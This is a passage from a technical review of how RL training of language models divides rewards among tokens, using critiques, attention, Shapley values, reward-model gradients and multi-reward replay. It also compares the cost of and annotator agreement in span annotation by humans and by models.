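The correct solution did little for larger models either, except for Olmo-3-32B on the puzzles, where it lowered the probability of the model's text after an error nearly as much as GPT-5.2's critique did (−0.41 versus −0.43).

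GPT-5.2 is far more capable than the model it criticized, so its critiques add its own reasoning to the solution that both models had. Using the model's own critiques is a fairer test of the argument, and the effect is then much weaker. For Qwen3-1.7B, the change for the written tokens is too small to distinguish from zero on either set of mathematics problems. Olmo-3-32B's own critiques produced larger shifts, from 0.40 to 0.54.

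Small models are poor at finding their own errors, even with the solution in front of them. Qwen3-1.7B quoted something within five sentences of a confirmed error in about 20% of its wrong answers, while GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67%. These answers are about 500 sentences long, so five random quotes would come that close to any one error about 10% of the time. In one answer, the small model had concluded that a residue in complex analysis was 0 instead of 1. GPT-5.2 quoted the three sentences that led to the mistake. The small model gave a correct reason but quoted its final answer and a line from its instructions.

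The scores cover the tokens after the wrong sentence, so they mostly measure whether the model would notice a mistake rather than whether it would avoid one. On the puzzles, GPT-5.2's critiques made a word such as "Wait" or "But" the most likely next token in 24% of the positions examined after errors, compared with 8% after correct sentences. With the correct solution in the prompt, the figure was 5% after both. Learning to stop and reconsider is useful in a long chain of reasoning, but it would help less in a short factual answer, where the false statement has already reached the reader.

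### What the quote and the reason contribute

Maniparambil and colleagues removed either the quotes or the reasons from GPT-5.2's critiques and repeated the test with Qwen3-1.7B. The cells have the same order as before:

| Critique | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes and reasons | +0.75, −0.62 | +0.99, −0.90 | +0.78, −0.54 |
| Reasons only | +0.48, −0.47 | +0.75, −0.58 | +0.61, −0.30 |
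| Quotes only | +0.71, −0.16 | +0.94, −0.39 | +0.69, −0.27 |

Without the reasons, the model still reacts in almost the same places but loses much of the push away from the error. When the larger Qwen3-8B rescored the answers after reading only quotes, the written tokens became more likely on the puzzles (+0.21) and barely changed on the harder mathematics (+0.03). Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the quote determines where the model reacts and the reason determines how.

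The roles of quotes and reasons overlap. Reasons alone preserve 64% to 78% of the shift at the error, since a reason such as "the second prize was in chemistry" also indicates which claim is false. On the harder mathematics, removing the quotes weakened the push away from the error about as much as removing the reasons did.

Text2Grad fixes the reward for a poor span at −1 in advance, so quoting the span is enough to set the direction of the update. With rescoring, the direction depends on whether the model can identify the error, and a quote alone may only repeat the model's own words without showing what is wrong with them.

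### Training on the rescored answers

The training experiments are small. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 logic puzzles with four to eight islanders, then tested it on 300 puzzles with nine to eleven. At each step the policy wrote 128 answers, and the critic critiqued 16 to 18 of the wrong ones, all from groups that also contained a right answer. Training then used the rescored probabilities to make tokens in the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it less likely, and ignored the critique's effect on all other tokens. The self-distillation in the table is RLCSD, an existing method that uses the correct solution.

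| Training | Critic | Larger puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% |
| Self-distillation from the solution | – | 56.7% |
| Self-distillation from the solution, with critiques | GPT-5-mini | 60.6% |
| Self-distillation from the solution, with critiques | The policy itself | 59.3% |

Critiques improved both methods, and the policy's own critiques were nearly as useful as GPT-5-mini's. But on new puzzles of the size used in training, the policy's own critiques lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5-mini's raised it to 75.4%. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

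Self-distillation from the solution gained 5.8 points over GRPO, slightly more than critiques did, even though a correct solution had almost no useful effect in the error tests. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because those tests used different models and RLCSD processes the signal differently. But a method whose signal doesn't respond to the errors can still train a better policy, so a high score on the error test is weak evidence that a signal will be good for training.

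The experiment also does not show whether rescoring was necessary. The critic had already quoted a wrong sentence, and Text2Grad would have given every token in it −1. Applying that fixed penalty to the same quotes would show how much the policy gains from reading the reasons.

Critiques might matter most when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO then gives every token an advantage of zero. Maniparambil and colleagues tested this case by training Olmo-3-7B-Think on four puzzles with 16 islanders, none of which it had solved in 64 attempts. They used the change in probability as the advantage in the marked error and gave the text before it a balancing positive credit. Over 30 steps, the model solved one puzzle by chance when trained with GRPO, and it solved two of the other three when trained with critiques. This shows that a model can learn from such groups, but four puzzles and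 one run of each method are too few to show how often it would.

The critic always had the correct solution in its prompt, even when the policy critiqued its own answers. Text2Grad's critic works without one on summaries and open-ended questions, which may have no single correct answer. Whether rescoring would help on those tasks depends on how well a model can criticize an answer without seeing a correct solution, which these experiments did not test.

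## Experiments that divide one score among tokens without annotation

A critique requires at least one extra model call per answer, and human annotation takes somebody's time. Without either, one can take the single score that a reward model already gives and work out each token's share of it. Span annotation is worth the extra effort only if it works better than this.

### Shares from the reward model's attention

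A reward model is usually a language model with a numerical output. Its score combines information from all the tokens in the answer, and its attention weights record how much each token contributes to that mixture. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the weights to divide the score:

$$r_t = \alpha_t R(y)$$

Here $R(y)$ is the score for the whole answer, and $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$ in the reward model's last layer, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The reward model already calculates these weights, so dividing the score takes almost no extra computation. If the false Curie sentence scored −1 and "physics" had 40% of the attention, "physics" would get −0.4.

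Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If an answer has a good part and a bad part and both attract attention, both get a reward or both get a penalty.

Chan and colleagues compared this division with a single reward at the end and with an equal split over all tokens. They trained GPT-2 for film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model for summaries and a 7-billion-parameter model for dialogue. The table gives the average reward over all of training, so it reflects how quickly the reward rose as well as its final level.

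| Placement of the reward | Positive film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 7.21 | 9.03 | 5.78 |
| Equal split | 6.60 | 9.03 | 6.44 |
| Split by attention | 8.32 | 9.18 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the equal split achieved 0.66 points of the 0.77-point gain, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered. The differences on summaries are within the margin of error. Only the film reviews show a clear benefit from the attention weights. In 69% of comparisons, a judge model preferred the dialogue policy trained with attention weights to the one trained with a final reward, but there was no such test for the equal split.

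Spreading the reward across tokens also made training more reliable. When the film reviews were 140 to 160 tokens long, runs that gave the reward only at the end often failed, while every method that spread it, including the equal split, remained stable.

Chan and colleagues present their division as potential-based shaping and conclude that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The shares do add up to the original score, so the ranking of answers doesn't change. But an early token's share depends on words that come after it, which biases the update, as can happen with annotators' marks. With an equal split of −1 over the nine Curie words, the last word, "physics", gets −1/9, even if another word in its place would have changed the whole score. The earlier words get the other eight ninths. An accurate value function doesn't make up for this, so "physics" gets only a ninth of the correction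 that a final reward would give it.

### Shares from removing parts of the answer

Attention weights show which tokens fed into a score, which is different from how the score would change without them. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, measure the change directly with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are parts of the answer. The share of part $i$ is

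$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for a text that contains only the parts in $S$, with blanks for the rest. In effect, the formula adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that part $i$ makes.

Suppose the reward model gives the false Curie sentence −1. It gives the true opening +0.5 on its own, and it gives "both in physics" 0 on its own, because those words alone make no claim. There are two possible orders:

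| Order | Change from "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes," | Change from "both in physics" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening first | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Ending first | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The shares add up to −1. SCAR places each share on the last token of its part, so "Prizes," gets −0.25 and "physics" gets −0.75. The right phrase gets most of the penalty, but the true opening gets a quarter of it because "both in physics" is false only in combination with the words before it. If an annotator had underlined only the ending, the opening would get 0.

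Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative. In one of SCAR's examples, a film review continues with "initially disturbing to sit through" and then praises a "powerful and moving story". The first phrase gets negative credit overall, while "moving" gets +4.0.

The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so a 53-token summary has about nine quadrillion. Cao and colleagues reduce this number with Owen values, an approximation that treats neighbouring parts as blocks. They also use a grammatical parser to divide text into phrases. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens as the parts and 7 with phrases. The rewards were similar, but Cao and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

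These are the final rewards on test prompts:

| Placement of the reward | Positive film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 6.86 | 1.60 | 6.93 |
| Equal split | 7.73 | 1.68 | 6.17 |
| Shapley values | 9.27 | 4.35 | 7.31 |

Here the equal split made dialogue worse, although it had helped in the experiment by Chan and colleagues, whose code and dialogue data SCAR uses. One explanation is that an equal split speeds up early learning, which raises the average over training, but leads to a worse final policy.

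The differences were smaller when measured by judge models than by the reward model. The judge models preferred SCAR's summaries to those from a final reward 61% of the time and to those from attention-based credit 60% of the time. In dialogue, the figures were 56% and 55%. SCAR has no control with shuffled shares, so it's hard to say how much of its lead comes from putting the credit in the right place.

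*Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same idea to personalized recommendations, and *SSVPO* applied it to the steps of a mathematical argument.

### Sentences first, then tokens

S2T-RLHF, the method in which Chen and colleagues use sentences as an intermediate unit, divides the score twice. To estimate each sentence's influence, it deletes up to three words from the sentence, one at a time, and records how the reward and the sentence's internal representation change. It then sets the sentences' shares with Nash bargaining, another rule from game theory. The rule maximizes

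$$\sum_i \log u_i$$

where $u_i$ measures how closely sentence $i$'s influence agrees with the combined influence of all the sentences. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, which discourages a division that leaves any sentence with almost nothing. Sentence $i$ then gets the fraction $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the reward. The aim is to stop one sentence from dominating the update, which is sensible when the score is noisy but less so when one sentence contains the only error.

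A small network, trained along with the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In practice, the resulting token shares $w_t$ adjust the advantage $A$ of the whole answer:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\eta) + \eta\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar{w}}\right)\right]$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average share and $\eta$ sets how far the shares can move a token's advantage from $A$. The shares are all positive, so a correct sentence in a bad answer still gets a penalty. The one-sentence Curie answer gains nothing from the first division.

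Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on a dialogue dataset. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, S2T-RLHF won 53% against a final reward and lost 36.5%, with ties in the rest. Against SCAR, it won about 48% and lost about 43%.

Their tests of the two stages don't clearly support the emphasis on sentences. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method to the sentence stage alone by 54.5% to 35.4%, about the same margin as over a final reward. This suggests that dividing the score by sentence did little to improve the answers. The full method's lead over the token stage alone was smaller, at roughly 49% to 42%. With a reward model as judge, however, the sentence stage did better than the token stage. The stronger evidence for using sentences is stability, since token-only training was more likely to become unstable early on at high learning rates. The emphasis on sentences also fits Text2Grad's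 poor result when most tokens had labels.

### Shares from the reward model's gradient

A reward model can also estimate how its score would change if a token were different. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (October 2026), Hu, Zhu and colleagues use this estimate to adjust GRPO. Their method, DATC, strengthens the update on tokens where it should raise the score most.

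The reward model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. One backward pass gives $f_t$, the direction in which a small change to the embedding at position $t$ would raise the score fastest. For every token $b$ in the vocabulary, with embedding $W_b$, the product $v_t(b) = W_b \cdot f_t$ then estimates how well $b$ would do in that position. Subtracting the average under the policy gives

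$$C_t(b) = v_t(b) - \sum_c p_t(c)\, v_t(c)$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the policy's probability for token $c$. A positive $C_t(b)$ means that $b$ should do better than the policy's average choice.

GRPO can change only the probability of the token the policy actually wrote, $y_t$, and the probabilities of the alternatives shift to compensate. The estimated effect of making $y_t$ more likely is

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p_t(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2\, C_t(b)\Big]$$

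with $\sigma$ the scale that GRPO uses to normalize rewards. DATC turns these numbers into weights that average 1 over the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{\exp(A d_t/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(A d_u/\tau)}$$

In a bad answer, $A$ is negative, so the largest weights go to the tokens that the policy should most avoid. In the experiments, DATC standardizes the $d_t$ within each answer and chooses $\tau$ so that every weight lies between ¼ and 4, which means that no token's advantage changes sign. It leaves the weights of a few formatting tokens at 1.

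The earlier policy writes "both" or "one" with equal probability. If the reward model's gradient scores "one" 2 points higher than "both" and $\sigma = 1$, then "both" has $d_t = -0.5$. If $A = -1.5$, then $A d_t = 0.75$ and "both" gets extra weight. After "both in", the alternatives "physics" and "chemistry" are equally false, and $d_t$ is 0 if the gradient scores them equally. DATC would then put the penalty on "both", where the sentence went wrong, two words before the word an annotator might underline.

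The formula has a weakness for confident mistakes. With two candidates whose estimated values differ by $\Delta$, it reduces to

$$d_t = \frac{2p(1-p)^2\,\Delta}{\sigma}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the token the policy wrote. The factor in front of $\Delta$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.0002 when $p$ is 0.99. An error that the policy makes almost every time therefore gets next to no extra weight.

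Hu and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 general instructions, with eight answers per instruction. The base models first had a little supervised fine-tuning. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, measures the percentage of comparisons a model wins against fixed reference answers.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 | 7.70 |
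| | DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 | 7.99 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | GRPO | 72.8 | 73.6 | 8.36 |
| | DATC | 73.7 | 74.9 | 8.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | GRPO | 9.7 | 2.8 | 5.61 |
| | DATC | 12.6 | 5.1 | 5.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | GRPO | 21.6 | 8.4 | 7.13 |
| | DATC | 27.1 | 9.4 | 7.45 |

DATC added between 5.7% and 9.1% to total GPU time. The gains for the instruction-tuned Qwen are smaller than the standard deviation across DATC's three runs, so they may be due to chance. DATC's answers were shorter than GRPO's by the end of training, so longer answers don't explain the gains for the two base models.

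The base Qwen model also served for a comparison with other ways of assigning credit:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| RED | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each answer | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| DATC, size of the effect without its direction | 1.5 | 1.2 |

P2T also uses the reward model's gradient, but only to estimate the effect of replacing each token, without considering how the policy's probabilities would shift. RED gives each token a reward equal to the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. RED's poor result in the table conflicts with *RED* (2024), which reports consistent gains over a single final reward. *RED* used different policies and algorithms, and the figures in the table come from experiments in a paper on a competing method.

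Shuffling is a control that most of the span experiments lack. It keeps the same weights but moves them to other tokens, and the result is worse than plain GRPO. All of DATC's gain on this model therefore depends on which tokens get the weight. With badly placed weights, the policy in the last row ended up worse than the untrained model.

Human evaluators also preferred the top-ranked method. Seven evaluators voted for the best of four anonymous answers to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 65%, GRPO 17%, P2T 15% and RED 3%.

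DATC needs a reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary and gives access to its gradients, which rules out unit tests and judges that only return a score. DATC also treats each position as independent, although one update to the model changes them all. Over 100 test batches, its predicted gain correlated at 0.62 with a more complete estimate.

### Replaying an answer for each reward

Many tasks have several rewards, as in Wu and colleagues' question answering. A program that writes database queries might earn one reward for using the required format, another if the query runs and a third if it returns the right result. GDPO normalizes each reward separately within a group of answers and adds up the resulting advantages, but every token in an answer still gets the same sum. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces MRTPO, which divides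 each reward among the tokens separately.

It uses the text that each checker works from, such as the format rules, the database's error message or a reference query. The policy processes its finished answer again with all of this text in the prompt, and once more with the text for reward $k$ left out. If a token's prediction changes, MRTPO treats the token as relevant to that reward:

$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}}\,\|\,p_t^{\setminus k}\big)}{\ln 2}}$$

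JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and $q_{k,t}$ runs from 0 to 1. Half of each reward's advantage $A_k$ stays evenly spread and the other half follows relevance:

$$A_t = \sum_k A_k\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar{q}_k}\right)$$

where $\bar{q}_k$ is the average relevance over the answer. MRTPO then rescales the advantages across the batch and limits how much of the total it can move.

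In one example, a query reads from a nonexistent table named "telefone". Removing the error message changes the prediction mostly at that word, so the word receives much of the penalty for a query that doesn't run. The opening and closing tags receive most of the credit for format.

This resembles the rescoring with feedback that Hübotter and colleagues used, but here the feedback only determines which tokens the reward goes to, and the reward still determines the direction of the update. The measure doesn't distinguish correct tokens from wrong ones, so a correct word next to the error can get extra blame if its prediction also changes.

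| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3 billion parameters | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Database queries, 7 billion | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Instructions with many constraints, 4 billion | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Instructions with many constraints, 7 billion | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Calls to real users' tools, 1.5 billion | 64.8 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| Calls to real users' tools, 3 billion | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.6 |

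MRTPO's final gains over GDPO are small, from 0.7 to 1.6 points, but it can learn much faster. After ten steps of training on tool calls, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the required format 97% of the time with MRTPO, 4% with GRPO and 2% with GDPO. A format reward depends on a few tags, and spreading it evenly across all tokens gives those tags very little of it.

MRTPO skips any reward that is the same for every answer in a group, so it replayed only 12% to 21% of the possible pairs of answers and rewards. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer than with GDPO.

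Two controls on database queries with the 7-billion-parameter model separate the parts of the gain:

| Token weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal (GDPO) | 71.55 |
| One set, shared by all rewards | 72.56 |
| A separate set for each reward (MRTPO) | 73.15 |
| Separate sets, shuffled within each answer | 71.03 |

With a shared set, the policy replays the answer with the information for all the rewards together, and the summed advantage is distributed using a single map of relevant tokens. This gives 1.0 of the 1.6 points, so knowing roughly which tokens matter adds more here than knowing which reward each one affects. Shuffling removes the entire gain, as it did for DATC. The other 0.6 points, from separate sets, are less certain because repeated runs of GDPO and MRTPO had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

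Zhai and colleagues also checked the locations against constraints whose relevant text is known. For satisfied constraints, about 30% of the relevance fell on the text that the checker reads, which was about 11% of the answer. When the constraint was a required closing phrase, the phrase received 40% of the relevance and made up 4% of the tokens. When an answer lacked required quotation marks, the relevance moved to its first token, where the opening mark should have been. The method therefore gives an omission a location, which the labels in *Rubrics to Tokens* do not.

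### Errors that the score misses

Suppose the reward model doesn't detect the error in the Curie sentence and scores the sentence +1 instead of −1. If the scores for the two parts on their own stay the same, the Shapley shares become +0.75 for the opening and +0.25 for "both in physics", so training rewards the false phrase. Dividing the score by attention would also give the phrase a positive share, and if the gradient doesn't favor "one" over "both", DATC has no basis for singling out "both". An annotator who knows about the chemistry prize would still mark the error.

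These methods get more information from a reward model than a single score. SCAR, for example, scores many incomplete versions of each answer. But all those scores come from the same model, so they share its faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a reward does not correct a faulty reward model. Chan and colleagues add that a method that optimizes a reward model better might also exploit its faults more, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

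MRTPO has more information to work with, because a reference query or an error message can reveal a mistake that a score alone would not. However, someone has to supply the reference, and MRTPO uses this text only to divide the score among tokens. If a wrong query happens to return the right result, it still gets a positive reward for correctness, and MRTPO assigns credit for it. DATC and MRTPO also have nothing to divide when all the answers in a group get the same rewards, whereas a critique can still mark the errors in those answers.

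None of these five methods was compared with a policy trained on spans that people marked or a critic quoted, so there is no evidence of which approach works better at equal budget. A fair test would start from one policy and one reward model, then use the same budget either to collect marks or to divide the existing score and train for longer. DATC and MRTPO would be hard to beat, since both improved on whole-answer training while adding at most 20% to the time per step.

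## Measurements of annotation cost and annotator agreement

Comparing span annotations with whole-answer scores at equal budget requires knowing how much the span annotations cost. Several of the training experiments recorded how long annotators took and what they were paid. Studies of translation quality give better evidence of how often two annotators mark the same words.

### Time and pay for human marks

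In the question-answering study by Wu and colleagues, workers took about 6 minutes per question, whether they were marking errors or comparing answers. Both tasks paid an average of $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour. Annotators in an earlier project took about 15 minutes to write an answer.

Marking errors and comparing answers both took six minutes per question, but the time per answer differed. A worker who marked errors dealt with one answer, noted which passage sentences it should have used, and rewrote it. A worker who made comparisons read four answers and judged all six possible pairs. In both tasks the workers could also see a human-written answer. Wu and colleagues argue that marking errors shouldn't require one, but spotting missing information is probably slower without it.

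CH-Wang and colleagues timed annotators with and without span marking on the same kind of material. Comparing two long answers took 419 seconds, and comparing them while also marking spans in both took 455. Marking therefore added only 36 seconds for someone already comparing answers. An average pair had about ten marked spans with nearly four ticked reasons each, which would leave 3.5 seconds for each span and its reasons. More likely, marking replaced some of the thinking that a comparison requires. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest much the same, since annotators had to read both answers closely and work out their reasons anyway. They did not time annotators who marked a single answer without a comparison, so the 36 seconds does not measure how long marking takes on its own.

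They also calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per preference pair, because one annotated pair of answers yields about ten training pairs. But they warn against simply counting pairs, and their results support the warning, because training on all the stepwise pairs was not significantly better than training on about a fifth of them.

Marking errors saves much more time when the alternative is correcting them. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, corrections took about five times as long as markings. The difference was 42 seconds per sentence after adjusting for annotator, talk and sentence length, which works out to roughly 10 seconds to mark a sentence and 50 to correct it. Each of the ten participants earned €100 for 2 to 4.5 hours of work. When they could choose, they marked 62% of the sentences and corrected the rest. Yet six of them said afterwards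 they preferred correcting, and some asked for a way to mark missing words.

Error annotation costs more when experts do it. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compares full MQM annotation with a simpler procedure, in which annotators mark each error as minor or major without naming its type and then score the whole passage. A typical annotator took 49 seconds per passage with MQM and 34 with the simpler procedure. The MQM experts also earned twice the hourly wage, so each passage cost nearly three times as much. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as asking for a score alone.

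### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who guess will still agree some of the time. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each label occurs. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and higher values as almost perfect.

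CH-Wang and colleagues had four annotators work on the same 100 items. Their choices of the better answer had a kappa of 0.47. If each answer in a pair wins about half the time, chance agreement ($p_e$) is about 0.5, and this kappa means that two annotators agree on about 74% of pairs.

Wu and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 300 examples and reported the raw percentage of agreement. The last column of the table gives estimates of kappa based on the share of errors in their data. These estimates are rough because the shares in the first two rows come from training sets that left out some of the text.

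| Label | Agreement | Share with an error | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence part is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| Sentence has an incorrect or unverifiable fact | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Answer lacks information | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

Workers agreed slightly more often about missing information than about irrelevance, but chance accounts for more of their agreement about missing information, because most answers lacked something. Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed more about each kind of error than about comparisons between whole answers.

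Agreement on exact spans was low in this study and negligible in the one by CH-Wang and colleagues, but neither study reports a figure. Ordinary kappa would not be suitable for calculating one because, as Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, it needs a fixed list of items to label, and people who mark text freely also decide where each item begins and ends. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore uses a chance-corrected measure designed for freely marked spans, alongside scores for how well the spans match.

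A common matching score is character F1, which is twice the number of characters that both annotators marked, divided by the sum of the numbers that each marked. If one reader of the false Curie sentence marks "physics" and another marks "both in physics", their spans have 7 and 15 characters and share 7, so the score is 14/22, or 0.64. If one marks "both" and the other "physics", the score is 0, although both noticed the same false claim. Both pairs agree completely when agreement is measured by sentence.

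Even professionals score low on this measure. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) found character F1 scores of 0.31 to 0.35 between translators who regularly do MQM work. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), no pair of annotators, human or machine, had a span F1 above 0.36 on a set of long web texts.

### Why annotators mark different words

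CH-Wang and colleagues think the variation reflects what people like. They did not ask annotators to mark every fault, so an annotator might well endorse a mark they had not made. Much of the variation could instead be noise from oversights and mistaken marks. Showing annotators someone else's marks helps distinguish the two explanations.

Riley and colleagues did this with translation experts, who could keep, change or delete existing marks and add new ones. The ranges cover two language pairs, and the percentage of added marks is relative to the number of existing marks.

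| Source of the existing marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same expert | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another expert | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

Experts accepted most of each other's marks and found many errors that the first expert had missed, but they sometimes accepted marks too readily. When Riley and colleagues added false error marks to words that no expert had marked, reviewers kept 13% of them in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one reviewer kept 79%. Agreement between separate groups of experts rose only slightly after both had reviewed existing marks, from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German.

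Annotators sometimes disagree with their own earlier work, which stable differences in taste cannot explain. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to repeat their work two months later, the new error marks overlapped the old ones in only 29% of cases. In Riley and colleagues' study, the experts could see their earlier marks and kept more than 80% of them. The two studies used different annotators, but the contrast suggests that annotators shown their earlier marks would keep many that they would not make again from scratch.

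Annotators also miss obvious errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked 76% of these passages, and annotators using the simpler procedure marked 56%, although they could also penalize the errors by lowering the overall score.

Kreutzer and colleagues measured whether annotators agreed on how much of each sentence was wrong, regardless of where the errors were. Agreement between annotators on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.20 for marking errors and 0.54 for correcting them. Individual annotators' agreement with themselves was 0.52 for marking and 0.82 for correcting. Disagreements about where an error begins and ends can't explain such low scores, because the measure doesn't depend on position.

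Other marks are wrong. Kasner and colleagues paid crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test to mark errors in short texts that language models had written from data about weather, phones and football. The researchers checked 108 of these marks and judged 45% fully correct and 29% incorrect. Most of the rest had the wrong error category, which matters less if training uses only the error's location.

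### Choosing the size of the rewarded unit

If the variation is mostly noise in where annotators place span boundaries, it is better to label a larger unit, such as the whole sentence, which Wu and colleagues used for factual errors. However, the label then no longer shows which words in that unit are wrong.

If annotators differ mostly because they miss errors, the unit can stay small, but the lack of a mark is then weak evidence that a word is right. Wang and colleagues' Text2Grad gives unmarked words a weight of 0, which neither rewards nor penalizes them. The +0.5 that Kreutzer and colleagues gave to unmarked words also rewards every error that the annotator missed.

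Several annotators can catch errors that one would miss. If each independently notices half of the errors, three will together notice 87.5%, but their mistaken marks also accumulate. Three annotators cost $4.95 per answer at the rate Wu and colleagues paid. The same money would buy one annotator's marks on each of three answers, and none of the training experiments compared these two options.

A larger annotation unit doesn't resolve differences of taste, such as when one reader wants background that another finds wordy, and a majority vote discards one of the views. CH-Wang and colleagues avoided this conflict by revising each answer according to a single annotator's marks.

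### The price and quality of machine marks

For Text2Grad, GPT-4o's critiques and quoted spans cost $0.0016 per summary, $0.0025 per program and $0.0036 per general answer, for a total of $72.65. Quoting a few phrases helped keep the cost down because it took about 40 tokens per general answer, compared with about 273 for labeling every token.

Text2Grad's own reward model annotated spans during training, which made each step 9% to 11% longer than with ordinary PPO. Wu and colleagues' three reward models, which are small classifiers and do not generate critiques, added only about 1% to training time compared with preference training.

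More recent prices vary with the method. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) describes a system that labels opinions in text for $0.017 to $0.036 per sentence, compared with about $0.55 for one human pass. The system's price is several times what GPT-4o cost for an entire answer, but it covers labels from three models and a step that resolves their differences. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 labeled 64 transcripts for ¥0.66, or about ¥0.01 each.

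The transcript study also shows that the task is easier when the items are fixed. Human annotators had a kappa of 0.87 with each other, and the three large models had kappas of 0.73 to 0.79 with the humans. A smaller, self-hosted model reached only 0.53 and cost far more, at ¥50.61.

Models and people both do less well with free spans. Kasner and colleagues judged 49.5% of the marks from six models fully correct, about the same as for their crowdworkers. The share was 56% for models that reason before they answer. These models date from early 2025 or before. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, people still agreed with each other significantly more than with the models on most kinds of error. The exceptions included major errors and mistranslations, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human annotators more than they agreed with each other.

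Wang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 3% of GPT-4o's annotations were incorrect, and the faults they describe are mainly loose or overly broad quotes. Kasner and colleagues found far higher error rates, but the two checks probably applied different standards.

*Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports a more consistent difference, with all the models it tested being stricter than the human annotators. The models often marked subtle errors, so some of the extra marks may be right. But a policy trained on the models' annotations would learn their standard rather than the human annotators'.

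### A budget for 10,000 examples

Human annotation of 10,000 examples costs $16,500 ($1.65 each) and takes 1,000 hours, while machine annotation costs $25 ($0.0025 each). The table also lists three other prices, assuming four sentences per answer for the system that charges by the sentence. The tasks differ, so the prices are comparable only by order of magnitude.

| Source of the marks | Price per example | 10,000 examples |
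|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, Wu and colleagues | $1.65 | $16,500 |
| Crowdworkers, Kasner and colleagues | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Three models and an adjudication step | $0.07–$0.14 | $680–$1,440 |
| o3-mini, Kasner and colleagues | $0.0036 | $36 |
| GPT-4o, Text2Grad's programs | $0.0025 | $25 |

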